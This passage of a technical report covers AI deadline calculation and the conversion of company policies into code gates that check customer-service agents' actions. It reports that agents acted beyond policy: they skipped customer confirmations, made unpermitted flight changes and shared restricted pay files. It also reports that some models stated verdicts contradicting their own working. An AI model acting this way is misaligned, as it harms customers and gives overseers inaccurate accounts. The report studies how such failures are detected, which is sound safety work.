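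In the Leiden system, a model reads the judgment and produces a graph of dated facts, with links that record how one date depends on another. The model processes the statute in the same way to extract the length of the period and the kind of event that starts it. A person confirms the counting convention once for each statute. The system then looks for a fact that matches the starting event, and code called the engine computes the deadline. If no fact matches, or several facts with different dates do, the system gives no answer and states the reason.

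When people supplied verified facts, the engine reproduced six of the seven rulings and both deadlines the judges had stated. In the remaining case, the judgment didn't give the conciliation dates. GPT-5.4, which read the judgments and statutes and answered directly, got three of seven rulings right. The comparison is unfair to GPT-5.4, which had to find the facts itself.

In the fairer test, the researchers ran the system 28 times without human help, using two models to read the judgments both in full and with the revealing passages removed. The system answered 14 times and got the ruling right in 12. It often abstained even when the model had found the right date, because the matching step failed to connect the statute's "effective date of termination" with a fact labeled "dismissal".

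Seven cases are too few to estimate an error rate, so the researchers made 427 variations. They moved the starting event in each case a day at a time, along with the earlier dates in the story, so that the claim went from in time to late. These are the results for Gemma 4 E4B, a small model that ran locally and served both as the system's reader and as the direct answerer:

| Share of rulings right | Direct answers | Model plus engine |
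|---|---|---|
| The 286 variations that both answered | 61.2% | 90.2% |
| The 141 variations that the system declined | 71.6% | No answer |
| All 427, counting no answer as wrong | 64.6% | 60.4% |

The system was much more accurate when it answered, but it answered only two thirds of the variations and was no better overall. With Llama 3.1 8B as the reader, it answered 41% of them and was right on 82.2% of those, compared with 54.6% for direct answers.

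Counting every abstention as wrong is harsh if a person can handle the declined cases. Even using the direct answers for the 141 abstentions would have brought the number correct to 359 of 427, or 84%. Unlike abstentions triggered by a confidence threshold, these result from a missing or disputed input, so the reviewer knows what to look for.

Wrong anchors caused most of the remaining errors. The system answered correctly 98.3% of the time when it used the right anchor and 53.8% of the time when it used a wrong one. Those percentages imply that 24 of its 28 wrong answers came from a wrong anchor.

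When a system picks the wrong anchor in a case, it usually does so in most of that case's 61 versions, so the versions are less independent than their number suggests. In one of the seven cases, the system was right on only 41.5% of the versions it answered. The engine also calculated the answers counted as correct, so the test can't reveal a misread statute. The legal rule can be checked only against the judges' own rulings.

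### Checking the working as well as the date

Comparing dates isn't enough, partly because a model's verdict can contradict its own working. In six of 21 direct answers from three GPT models in the tribunal study, the working showed that the claim was late but the stated verdict was that it was in time. GPT-5.4 did this in two of its seven answers, even though its working was correct. A check on the date alone would pass such an answer, and anyone who acted on the verdict would treat a late claim as timely.

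The output format may have contributed, because it put the verdict before the arithmetic. The models may have chosen a verdict first and then failed to revise it. In Huyut's bank, too, some models listed an action before working out that the deadline had passed. A simple fix is to give the software the deadline and the date of the claim and have it compare them, instead of asking the model for a verdict.

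The other finding is that a smaller model reached a correct basic deadline through two errors that canceled out. Suppose a model did the same with the supplier's notice by counting the day of service and also treating Christmas Eve as a holiday. Its day one is 18 December, its day five is 28 December, and its day ten is 5 January, which is correct, and every date check passes. But for a notice served in March, the second mistake has no effect, and the model's deadline is a day early.

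A verdict can be right by luck even more easily than a date. The Leiden system working alone reached 12 correct verdicts, but only nine of them also had the right number of days. In one of the other three, the anchor was 206 days too early, and the system mistook a workplace grievance for the tribunal claim. A company that scored only the verdicts would have counted that case as a success.

The software can check the working only if the model returns its inputs and its list of days along with the date. The software can then compare the inputs with the verified ones, the list with the function's count, and the final date with the last day on the list. In the Christmas Eve example, comparing the inputs would expose both errors even though the date is correct.

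Some of this is possible without knowing the right answer. The Leiden researchers asked models six related questions about each case, including the deadline $d$, the date of the claim $p$, and the number of days late $\delta$. Whatever the facts, the answers have to satisfy

$$\delta = p - d, \qquad \text{in time} \iff \delta \le 0$$

When GPT-5.4 answered each question separately, its answers contradicted one another in four of the seven cases. When it answered all six questions together, the contradictions disappeared, but it got four rulings right instead of five. Gemma also stopped contradicting itself, and its correct rulings fell from four of six to two of seven. Consistency checks are therefore good for finding some errors, but passing them is poor evidence that an answer is right.

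### What one month after 31 January means

Periods in months raise a problem that periods in days don't. Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024), in *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law*, show that adding days to a date always has a single answer, but adding months may not. One month after 31 January 2023 would be 31 February, so the programmer has to choose a convention:

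| Convention | Result | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Round down | 28 February | Java's date library, Python's dateutil, the EDATE function in spreadsheets |
| Round up | 1 March | Available as an option in the researchers' library |
| Carry the extra days over | 3 March | The date command in GNU coreutils |
| Refuse | An error | The default in Catala, a programming language for law |

Two programs can therefore both be free of bugs and still disagree about a deadline. Even a single program can be inconsistent. In Google Sheets, adding 18 years to 29 February 2004 gives 28 February 2022, but another function counts only 17 full years between those two dates.

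Adding months also doesn't follow the usual laws of arithmetic. With rounding down, adding one month to 31 March and then another gives 30 May, while adding two months at once gives 31 May. The order of steps can also change the result of a rule such as "three months less one day". For a period beginning on 30 November 2026, adding three months gives 28 February 2027, and subtracting a day gives 27 February. Subtracting the day first gives 29 November, and adding three months then gives 28 February. The engine in *Time as Structure* adds the months first and has explicit rules for month-ends.

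The choice between these results is a legal question. French civil procedure, for example, rounds down when computing deadlines, but other areas of law may have no rule for this. Catala stops with an error by default, so someone has to choose a convention, while Java rounds down without a warning.

Monat and colleagues also built a tool that runs a calculation under both rounding rules and reports whether the outcome can differ. They applied it to a Catala program for French housing benefits of about 20,000 lines, including the text of the law. The tool found two ambiguous date calculations automatically, and 16 more after the researchers extracted some durations by hand. In one case, the result depended on how the program treats someone born on 29 February.

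### A verified program for German deadlines

Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe how to write the deadline rules of the German Civil Code in a language based on Catala and prove properties of the resulting program. The rules have four parts:

- If an event triggers the period, counting starts the next day. If the period starts on a named date, that date counts.
- A period in months ends on the corresponding day of the final month.
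- If that month has no such day, the period ends on its last day.
- If the deadline falls on a Saturday, Sunday or public holiday, it moves to the next working day.

The program treats the rule for events as the general case and the rule for named dates as an exception. Before the program runs, a checker confirms that exactly one of the two rules applies to each input. A tool called a solver then searches for an input that breaks a stated property. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the property holds for every possible date, which testing on examples could not establish.

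Heydari and Leowald give two such properties. The deadline is never earlier than the trigger, and never earlier than the date the program computed before moving it to a working day. These checks cover all inputs but are only partial, because a program that left out the weekend rule, or one that always counted the day of the event, would satisfy both.

They also state that the checker verifies the calculations themselves. This can only mean that the results follow from the rules as someone encoded them, and they acknowledge that if a rule were encoded wrongly, the checker would verify a wrong conclusion. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), whose company is building a rule engine of this kind, likewise say in *Confidently Wrong* that it moves the uncertainty from the answer to the written rules.

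This could easily happen with the paper's own summary, in which a period in months ends on the day corresponding to "the day preceding the trigger". If "trigger" means the first day counted, a one-month period after an event on 10 March correctly ends on 10 April. If it means the event, the period ends on 9 April. Both properties would still hold whichever reading a programmer encoded.

The proofs don't cover the facts either. Under the German rules, a ten-day period that starts with an event on Friday 18 December 2026 ends on Monday 28 December, the date that was wrong under the supplier's contract. If the event is on 16 December, the tenth day is Saturday the 26th, and the weekend rule moves the deadline to the same Monday. A wrong event date can therefore give the same deadline as the correct one, and only a check of the inputs would find the error.

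Heydari and Leowald propose this system but haven't tested it against other approaches. They suggest checking the encoded rules against worked examples from legal commentaries. An example with an event on 10 March would have exposed the wrong reading.

### Models that write or call date code

A model can also write the date code itself. *SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) tested this on questions that combine date arithmetic with conversion between calendars, such as finding the Gregorian date ten days after a given date in the Islamic calendar. Six models that answered directly, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 34.5% accuracy. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, reached 59.3%. GPT-4o reached 95.3% when it wrote a short program and could call a calendar converter. Most of the remaining errors came from programs that failed to run or contained subtle bugs.

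Newer models would probably do better without code, but the gain from using it is still impressive. The gain is only in the calculation, though, because every question stated the starting date, the number and the unit, and the model never had to decide which days count.

Ready-made date tools leave that decision to the model. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, gave models a tool that adds a number of days to a date. It has no input for business days, holidays or whether the first day counts. A model that calls it with 18 December and ten days gets 28 December, which is correct for calendar days but wrong for business days. To get 5 January, the model would have to enter 18 days, which it could know only if it had already counted the business days some other way.

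It's also risky to let the model decide when to use code. Sun and colleagues found that telling models to use tools sparingly reduced calls on hard tasks as well as easy ones. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B to first consider whether it needed a tool, its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it described the calls without making them. Deadline software should run its check every time.

No published study appears to measure how often a model passes the wrong unit or anchor to date code when reading a contract. The closest evidence is an audit in *Time as Structure*, which used a language model to extract date rules from 41 contracts, such as "one month after the agreement enters into force". Ten rules were complete enough to run, and only three were correct. One had the right period but the wrong anchor, counting 21 days from the date of a letter instead of from the agreement's entry into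 force. The other six didn't reflect a real deadline rule in the text.

The durations were almost always consistent with the extracted periods, so checking the arithmetic would have revealed little. All three correct rules came from sentences that named the starting event right next to the period. Contracts that define their terms many pages from the deadline would presumably be harder.

Extracting the rules twice and comparing the results helps a little. In a separate test, the researchers had a model translate the same documents into Catala. The two versions disagreed on six values, and one of these disagreements exposed a duration that the first extraction had misread because of a scanning error. But most fields appeared in only one version, so they couldn't be compared, and a comparison would miss a date that both versions misread in the same way.

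People can make the same kind of mistake. In *Bowles v. Russell*, a US case that Monat and colleagues cite, a court gave a man 17 days to file an appeal when the rules allowed 14. He filed within the 17 days, but his appeal failed because it was late. A date function given 17 days would have returned the same deadline the court set.

A reviewer is more likely to catch a wrong input if the software displays it. In a small pilot of the Leiden tool on three Dutch and EU immigration documents, a legal professional found a deadline counted from the date of a decision, although under the statute it runs from the date of notification. The tool hadn't stated that assumption. Showing "counted from: date of decision" beside the deadline, along with the sentence that date came from, would let a reviewer check the starting date against the statute without redoing the count.

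## Turning written policies into checks, and what the checks miss

The deadline function encodes one rule, and a person can compare its five inputs with the contract. A company that lets a language model act on its behalf usually has a manual of rules, each of which applies to certain actions and depends on certain records. To enforce the manual in code, someone has to decide, for each sentence, which action to stop, what to test and where to get the facts.

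Some policy sentences are easy to turn into checks. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) uses the example of an in-car assistant that must close any window open more than 20% when it turns on the air conditioning. The executable version fetches the window positions and requires a closing command for every window open more than 20%.

### How NOMOS turns a manual into rules

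Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a system that converts whole policies for customer service agents like the assistant in Huyut's simulated bank. The result is a gate, a piece of code that tests each action before the company's systems carry it out. NOMOS builds the gate in four steps:

1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model, Gemma 4 26B, reads each clause and proposes rules of the form "block when …", choosing each condition from a fixed list. It does this five times, and the system keeps only the rules that most runs produce.
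3. Ordinary code tests whether each proposed rule can work, and repairs or discards it if not.
4. Ordinary code writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.

People prepare the list of conditions in advance. It has 34 entries for three kinds of business, and separate code evaluates each entry.

For example, the policy "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the flight-update action for basic economy bookings. The gate accepts facts only from the company's systems and the customer's own messages, so an agent can't satisfy a rule by writing that the customer has agreed. When the gate blocks an action, it returns the rule and its source sentence, and the agent can try something else.

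The third step is necessary because many of the proposed rules can't work. For example, one retail clause requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every action until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookups used for authentication, so no customer could ever be authenticated. The third step exempted those two lookups from the rule. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the tests and repairs, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

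The third step checks, for instance, that the action exists and that the agent has some way to meet the condition. But it doesn't compare the rule with the policy text, so a rule can pass and still mean something different from its source sentence. The majority vote among five runs also keeps a misreading if the model makes it in most of them.

NOMOS therefore adds a replay test. It applies the rules to past conversations of an agent that had no gate, and counts how often each rule would have blocked an action in a conversation that ended successfully. In a trial on a telecom policy, the compiler had reversed a clause. The policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the rule blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule passed the third step, but the replay test flagged it because it blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

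The replay finds only rules that block too much. A rule that is too lenient, or missing altogether, blocks nothing and raises no alarm.

### Violations with and without the gate

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, a customer service simulation. They ran 50 airline tasks five times each and 114 retail tasks four times each, with Gemma 4 26B playing both the agent and the customer. To avoid grading the gate by its own rules, they wrote a separate checker by hand, with 16 airline rules and 11 retail rules, and applied it to every executed action that could change a record.

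| Domain | Gate | Actions executed | Violations | Rate | Rate if one "yes" can cover several actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Off | 353 | 234 | 66.3% | 36.8% |
| Airline | On | 116 | 3 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Retail | Off | 611 | 188 | 30.8% | 13.6% |
| Retail | On | 582 | 40 | 6.9% | 5.3% |

The violation rate fell 26-fold for the airline and 4.5-fold for retail under a strict reading of the policies, in which every action needs its own "yes" from the customer. If a customer can approve several announced actions at once, the reductions are 14-fold and 2.6-fold. The last column is there because both policies require the customer's confirmation before a change, and skipping it was the most common violation.

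The airline agent also carried out far fewer actions with the gate on, because the gate refused 226 attempts. This doesn't seem to have hurt its work. It completed 47.6% of airline tasks with the gate and 39.2% without, while in retail the agent completed 50.2% with the gate and 52.4% without. Both differences could be due to chance. The same ten airline rules also cut the violation rate of a different agent model, Llama 3.3 70B, from 86.9% to 7.1%.

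Yu and colleagues also built a model reviewer like the one Kang and colleagues used for airline agents. With this reviewer, task success was about the same as with the gate, but the simulations took 74% longer. When a smaller model was the reviewer, the agent completed only 16% of tasks in all five attempts, compared with 32% under the gate.

### Clauses that never became rules

These violation rates cover only the clauses in the hand-written checker. To see what it missed, Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge 160 of the executed actions, 100 of which the checker had passed. With the full policy in its prompt, Claude flagged 14 of those 100 as violating clauses the checker didn't contain. In some cases the agent had changed a flight's origin or destination, or had accepted a reason for cancellation that the insurance didn't cover.

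Some of the 14 may be false alarms, because Claude made factual mistakes elsewhere in the audit. In four cases, it ruled that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation window, a comparison that code gets right every time.

The audit also found three violations of two retail rules that the checker had tested inadequately. When the researchers added rules to cover them, the measured retail violation rate rose from 27.7% to 30.8% without the gate and from 3.3% to 6.9% with it. The improvement shrank from about eightfold to 4.5-fold, although the agents' behavior had not changed. The true rates under the full policies are probably even higher.

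Of the 40 retail violations that got past the gate, 21 broke those same two rules, which the gate lacked. Another 14 involved missing confirmations, mostly because the gate had the confirmation rule but NOMOS hadn't attached it to changes of a customer's address.

A company can check whether its rules omit any part of a policy by listing the policy's requirements and matching each to at least one rule, as *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends. The paper also warns that a model translating a policy into rules may invent a rule or misstate a condition, and this matching can miss either mistake.

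Finding a misstated rule requires comparing its meaning with that of the written policy. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, translated 714 sentences about who may access which records into rules. If a sentence lets a user see a patient's medical identifier but the rule grants access to the whole record, tests of the rule's structure won't catch the error, because the rule is well formed. In an earlier study, such tests caught only 9.2% of the errors of meaning that researchers had planted.

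Habib and colleagues' system turns each rule back into an English sentence and asks a model whether the original sentence means the same thing. This comparison and a few coded tests flagged 10.5% of the sentences, about 75, for a person to review. About two thirds of the flagged sentences were correct, but they included 26 of the 31 sentences with errors, leaving five among the other 639. This is worthwhile for a company that would otherwise have to check every rule by hand. But the model's comparison starts from the rules, so it can't check a clause that produced no rule.

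In *interwhen* (2026), a model writes a precise specification of the policy, then code, then a proof in the proof checker Lean that the code matches the specification. A person still has to confirm that the specification matches the policy, which is the same limit formal proof has in the German deadline program.

### Facts that the agent never sees

Even a perfectly encoded rule can't be applied without the relevant facts. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, study cases in which the agent can't see the deciding fact. In one, a user asks an assistant to share a folder of onboarding documents with a new engineer. One file, "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only managers and the personnel department may read. Nothing in the file's name or the folder indicates the restriction, and the assistant shares the file.

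Their benchmark, PhantomPolicy, has 60 cases like this and 60 similar ones in which the action is allowed. Wu and Gong ran five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and people reviewed all 600 resulting records. The models broke the policy in 90 to 98% of the risky cases. Instructions in the prompt to be proactive and not ask unnecessary questions encouraged this. Adding the general policy rules to the prompt, without the facts about particular people and files, cut violations in the risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%.

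Wu and Gong then gave the missing facts to a checking program called Sentinel. It holds the organization's records as a network of people, documents, projects and groups. For each proposed action, it works out how the action would change the network and tests seven conditions, such as whether internal data would reach someone outside the company. It allows the action, blocks it or asks for clarification.

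Sentinel's verdicts were 93.0% accurate, with 5 false alarms and 37 missed violations. A filter that searched only the visible text, for terms such as sums of money and words about pay, was 68.8% accurate. In ten of the missed violations, Sentinel asked for clarification. Wu and Gong counted these as failures to block, though in practice a person might have stopped those actions. But the test favored Sentinel, because the records were complete and Wu and Gong designed the seven conditions to cover the benchmark's eight kinds of violation.

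The checker quickly got worse as records went missing. In a separate test, it caught every violation until Wu and Gong deleted people and documents from the records at random. Detection fell to 87% with 90% of the records left and to 52% with half left. Removing just the labels that mark people and documents as internal or external cut detection to 40%.

A deadline check has the same weakness, for example when the delivery record is missing. If a check needs three facts, and each is on file for 95% of notices independently of the others, it can run on only about 86% of them, since

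$$0.95^3 \approx 0.86$$

It is easy to overlook the choice of what the code should do when a fact it needs is missing. In NOMOS, a rule that forbids an action under some condition allows the action if the relevant fact is missing, while a rule that requires a condition blocks it. Deadline software should instead report that it couldn't check the date and say which input was missing.

### When the check applies the wrong rule

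Suppose the supplier's contract excludes public holidays in England instead of naming 25 December and 1 January. Boxing Day falls on a Saturday in 2026, so England has a substitute holiday on Monday 28 December. For the notice served on 18 December, the tenth business day is now Wednesday 6 January 2027.

| Calendar in the code | Weekday holidays in the period | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The two dates in the original contract | 25 Dec, 1 Jan | Tue 5 Jan |
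| England | 25 Dec, 28 Dec, 1 Jan | Wed 6 Jan |
| Scotland | 25 Dec, 28 Dec, 1 Jan, 4 Jan | Thu 7 Jan |

If the code still has the first calendar, it will reject a model's correct answer of 6 January and approve the wrong answer, 5 January. The check itself will make this kind of wrong-rule error for every notice served on a working day from 11 to 24 December. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which uses coded rules to control agents' tools, makes the general point that "determinism is not the same as correctness".

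Two coded checks can share a mistake. NOMOS's rule about basic economy blocks every use of the flight-update action, but the airline's policy lets these customers upgrade their cabin if they keep the same flights. The researchers' hand-written checker had the same error, so it agreed with all 228 refusals that the compiled airline rules would have made in the conversations without a gate. The researchers found the mistake only when they compared disputed refusals with the policy. Ten of the 234 airline "violations" were cabin changes that broke no other rule in the checker. Without them, the violation rate before the gate would be 63.5%.

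### Rules that code can't settle

If a contract requires "reasonable notice", counting the days is not enough to check whether a party complied. Fourteen days might be plenty to end an office cleaning contract but far too little to stop supplying a part that nobody else makes. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that words like "reasonable", "good faith" and "material" are often vague on purpose, to leave room for context. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the open texture of law.

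If a contract requires "reasonable notice", a programmer could define that as 30 days so that the check always gives an answer. But the contract doesn't say 30 days, so the check would enforce a different rule. The company might still use the check to flag cases for internal review, as long as nobody treats the result as a finding about the contract.

Formal logic can only combine judgments that the model has already made. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) separates objective criteria, such as the weight of a bag, from subjective ones, such as whether a message is meant to cause harm. Its method helps less with subjective policies because the model makes errors when it extracts the facts, before the logic runs.

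Many clauses combine requirements that code can check with requirements that it can't. The airline's confirmation clause requires the agent to list the details of an action and then get an explicit "yes". Code can look for the "yes", but Yu and colleagues left the listing of details out of their checker because they didn't consider it machine-checkable. In a clause that requires "reasonable notice of at least 30 days", code can test the 30-day minimum but not whether the notice was reasonable. Splitting the clause leaves the reviewer to judge only reasonableness.

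Models aren't reliable at deciding which rules can be checked by code. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) contrasts a requirement to keep logs for 24 months, which a few lines of code can check, with a requirement that a disclosure be adequate, which no code can. When several models were asked which rules are checkable, the answers they agreed on were 97 to 99% precise if the models made different mistakes. Precision was only 83% on an agent's own rules, where the models made the same mistakes.

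The paper recommends writing the check and testing how it behaves. The check should read only fields that the agent can't edit, and its verdict should change when those fields change but not when the record is reworded. For example, a deadline check passes if moving the delivery date moves the deadline and rephrasing the letter doesn't. A check that uses the wrong holiday calendar would also pass, so this procedure shows that a rule is computable but not that the check encodes it correctly.

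### False alarms and upkeep

A strict rule can have bad results even when it is arguably right. In one airline conversation, the customer confirmed a booking, the booking failed because of a formatting error, and the agent tried again. The gate blocked the second attempt because the customer's confirmation counted only for the first. The agent then apologized and transferred the customer to a person instead of asking for confirmation again.

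Yu and colleagues had Claude judge 109 actions that the gate would have refused in conversations that ended successfully. Claude considered 57 of them permitted. In 48 of those, it disagreed with the gate over whether one "yes" can cover several actions, which the company has to decide. Claude was wrong about six retail refusals, and the gate was wrong to refuse the other three actions, which were cabin upgrades. The gate therefore made few clear errors in this sample, but a company that lets one "yes" cover several actions would find it frustrating.

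Updating the rules themselves can be cheap. Compiling the airline policy took 40 model calls on the researchers' own server, or $1.02 with a commercial model. Maintaining what the rules depend on is harder. People have to write new conditions for a new kind of business, keep the records current, and notice when laws or holidays change. In September 2022, for example, the UK government gave nine days' notice of a bank holiday for Queen Elizabeth's funeral, which moved deadlines that were already running.

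*ToolGuardian* recommends mutation tests, in which someone deliberately breaks a rule to see whether any test fails. For the deadline function, a developer could delete 28 December from the English calendar and rerun the tests. If they all still pass, they can't detect that the holiday is missing. The expected dates should come from someone who worked them out from the contract without using the function.

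### Code first, then confidence

When code can compute the answer from verified inputs, the model's confidence in its own answer hardly matters, because the company can use the computed date. The company can reserve confidence and human review for cases the code can't decide because a fact is missing or the clause calls for judgment.

In the invented example of 1,000 deadlines, 100 were wrong, and a confidence threshold of 0.9 referred 126 cases for review and missed 64 errors. Suppose the company has verified inputs for 900 of the notices, and errors are equally common in the other 100. If those inputs and the code are right, the check finds all 90 errors in the 900. Applying the same threshold to the other 100 would refer about 13 notices and miss about 6 of the 10 errors, including 5 caused by wrong rules. Having a person read all 100 would take fewer reviews than the original 126 and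 could catch all 10 errors.

The leftover notices are probably harder than average, since the code often couldn't handle them because of a missing definition or an unusual clause. The company would need to set a new threshold using only cases the code couldn't handle. If too few of those cases have known answers, it can still use confidence to decide which notices a person reads first, but it shouldn't accept any of them unread.
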